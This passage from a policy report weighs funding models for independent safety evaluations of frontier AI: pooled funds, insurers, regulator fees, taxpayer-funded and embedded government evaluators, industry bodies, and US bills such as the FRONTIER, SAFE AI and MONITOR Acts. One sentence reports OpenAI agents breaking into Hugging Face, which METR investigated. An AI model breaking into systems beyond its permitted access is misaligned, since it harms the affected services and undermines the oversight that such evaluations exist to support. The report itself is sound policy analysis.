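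Past experience with insurers is not very encouraging. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether those customers have the safeguards they claim. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no good way to verify their customers' security. They could price the risk but did little to reduce it. An employee of the AI Underwriting Company, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, also worries that insurers may use legal manoeuvres to shield their customers from claims instead of helping them prevent harm.

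Frontier developers should be easier to inspect than the thousands of businesses that buy cyber insurance, because there are so few of them and a law could make access a condition of cover. Competition between insurers is a harder problem. If a developer has a 1% chance of a large claim each year, an insurer that charges it too little has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one, and during that time it will win customers from more careful rivals.

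Private insurers also can't cover the largest disasters. Trout (2024) proposes that the government cover them through a compulsory programme for developers whose models exceed a training compute threshold. Developers would pay the government according to the risk they create, so the government could influence their incentives directly instead of through an insurer. The government would also have to measure each developer's risk and resist pressure to charge less. Trout's financial argument for the programme doesn't extend to human extinction, since no government could pay for that either.

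### Fees to a regulator, or taxes

A regulator could charge developers and choose the evaluators itself, much as the FDA charges drug companies and assigns its own reviewers. The regulator would also receive the report, and if it had the FDA's powers, it could refuse approval after a bad finding. This is the only arrangement considered so far in which one body controls the money, the choice of evaluator and the consequences.

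The cost to the companies would be small. According to Roll Call, a draft of the Great American AI Act, from which the FRONTIER Act developed, would have authorised $100 million a year for three years for CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, plus verifiers' licence fees. If five developers split the $100 million equally instead of taxpayers paying it, each would owe $20 million a year, about 0.1% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in nine months.

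An agency that depends on fees may start to treat the companies that pay them as customers. Drug companies paid the FDA in exchange for review deadlines, and the disputed studies described earlier suggest that rushing to meet a deadline can be risky. Congress could avoid trading fees for deadlines by setting the fee in law and requiring companies to pay it regardless of what the evaluators find or how long they take.

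Taxpayers could fund evaluators entirely. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK's AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while METR has between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research has 15 to 20. The government can still cut AISI's budget, though no company can. In the US, the draft Great American AI Act would have ended CAISI's authority three years after enactment. That would probably have made it harder for CAISI to recruit people who could earn far more at a developer, although the draft did allow higher pay for critical technical experts.

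Public testing also becomes a bottleneck if the agency is too small. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that a check before release is effective only to the extent that CAISI can keep up with releases. The institute also makes the best case for public testing, which is that with only about five frontier developers to assess, a government programme could be faster and more independent than a private market that has to start from nothing. Governments can also bring in outside experts. The EU appointed 60 independent experts in June, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

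### Government evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator that refuses a company's money can still need its help. The Next Web reports that METR used about $400,000 of API credits to investigate the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI supplied the credits for free, and METR used them on a model from the same family as the ones under investigation. A government evaluator with a desk at the company and a legal right to its records and computing would not need the company's permission to use them.

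The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would create such a role. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Models would have to meet the government's safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. A company couldn't remove these evaluators at the end of a pilot, as OpenAI can with the private evaluators now working inside it.

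Inspectors who spend years at one company may come to share its assumptions or hope to be hired by it. Rotating inspectors regularly and making them wait before they could work for that company would help, though each measure would deprive the government of some of its most experienced people.

Political misuse could be a bigger danger. An administration could use its evaluators to delay the models of a company it disliked, or to treat a favoured rival more leniently. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's own proposals reflect its experience as the target of a "capricious executive branch". A right to appeal to a court would protect companies from such delays, but it would do little about lenient treatment, because the company that benefited wouldn't appeal.

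### Testing organised by the industry

Companies could also organise outside testing themselves without waiting for a regulator, as German businesses did for steam boilers. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It was the beginning of TÜV, whose inspectors now check products including cars and medical devices. Koivula and Tlaie use this history to argue for creating trusted inspectors before a disaster.

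But a boiler explosion could destroy the owner's factory, so owners had a strong reason to want honest inspections. Much of the harm from an AI disaster, by contrast, would fall on people with no connection to the developer.

A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers in October 2026 would require developers to undergo outside evaluation, but would let evaluators certify themselves, without a licence or any government standards. Hashim reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted auditors would compete to offer the "least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the part that overrides state laws, and suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other problems.

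One advantage of Anthropic's approach is that a new evaluator could start work without waiting for an agency to write licensing rules. The July version of the FRONTIER Act allows 180 days for writing those rules, and a developer might release several models in that time. A licensing law could also avoid this delay by allowing temporary licences.

In a September blog post quoted by CIO Dive, OpenAI said it would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments, and CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company endorsed mandatory third-party reviews. A developer could support such a requirement and still want to choose and pay the reviewer.

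The table compares the options as their supporters describe them, with the likely effects where a proposal leaves something open.

| Who pays | Independence from the developer | Size and stability of funding | Access to unreleased models | Expertise | Political exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | High if outsiders control it | $47.5–$250 million a year from five companies, which could leave | Still needs permission | Can hire any qualified group | Low |
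| Developer, to a licensed verifier | Low unless the regulator revokes licences | Enough for the work, but from very few clients | Could be a legal right | High, because verifiers specialise | Medium, through licensing |
| Insurer | High if it could lose a lot | Depends on liability law and the size of the policy | Could be a condition of cover | Insurers would have to buy it | Low once the law is in place |
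| Regulator, from fees | High | Steady if the law sets the fee | Could be a legal right | Limited by government pay | High |
| Government, from taxes | High | £66 million a year in the UK; depends on annual budgets | Needs permission unless the law changes | AISI has over 100 technical staff | High |
| Government, with evaluators inside companies | High, but may weaken over time | Depends on annual budgets | Best of all the options | Limited by government pay | Highest |
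| Customers | Medium | Small, and mostly after release | Rarely any | Varies | Low |
| Industry body | Low | Could be large, but the companies decide | Good, on the companies' terms | High | Low |

### Who would pay under the bills before Congress

By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Two rely on private verifiers, whom the developer would probably pay.

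The July text of the FRONTIER Act is the clearest about who would pay. All frontier developers would have to publish reports on their models, but only two groups, defined by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years, would have to pay for outside checks. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows its own safety framework. It could pay the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending would also have to retain a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough.

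Verifiers would have to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry, even though the industry would pay them. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a verifier could see the company's unredacted records at any time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defends the design as a way to use the industry's specialists while the government sets the licensing criteria and intervenes only in emergencies.

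Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. The new version still relies on independent verifiers, so the developer probably still pays. Unlike the July version, it would not override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. It also uses independent verifiers instead of government testers, which suggests the developer would pay, although a public fund could pay the verifiers without changing the rest of the system.

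Under the SAFE AI Act, by contrast, evaluators would work for the government, so taxpayers would pay them unless Congress added a fee for developers. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start.

The White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Developers that choose their own auditors to meet this deadline will be working with them before any of the bills can pass. A later law that assigned auditors by lottery or through a fund would have to end those arrangements, which both the companies and the auditors would have reasons to oppose.

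### Who has to prove what

Some critics think that changing the payer doesn't address the main problem. *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluations put the burden of proof on the public, because companies may carry on until an outsider shows that a particular system is dangerous. The essay says companies should have to prove that their research is safe before they continue, since leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction. It adds that evaluators can't provide that proof, because even AISI states that it doesn't aim to designate any system as "safe".

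The essay also criticizes evaluators' use of charitable and public money to test companies' products for free. Its author knows of no model that outside evaluations have blocked or delayed. Anthropic did act on Apollo Research's warning about Claude Opus 4, but it was free to ignore it, which supports the essay's point about power.

Several readers disagreed with the essay in the comments. One pointed out that a law restricting AI companies would need someone to enforce it, and will be easier to pass if capable evaluators already exist. Another compared AI to medicines. The United States greatly strengthened its drug regulator in 1962, after a public outcry over a disaster, partly because it could build on weaker rules already in place. The essay's criticism is persuasive against voluntary evaluations as a substitute for regulation, but much less so against evaluations in general, because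 a company that had to prove its model safe would need even more of them.

The proposals before Congress divide the burden between the government and the developer differently. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court wouldn't have to defer to the department or the evaluators. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could act first but would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. The MONITOR Act puts the most burden on the developer, which couldn't release an advanced model until the government approved it.

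The burden of proof also affects how much testing a developer wants to pay for. To have a good chance of a clear answer, the laboratory trial with novices would have needed almost 900 people, which would have cost about $11 million at the trial's actual cost per participant. If the government has to prove danger, an unclear result lets the release go ahead, so the developer has no commercial reason to fund the larger trial. If the developer has to prove safety, an unclear result keeps its model off the market, and $11 million is little to spend on a clearer one. The developer would also gain much more from a friendly evaluator, so requiring it to prove safety makes it more important that someone else chooses the evaluator.
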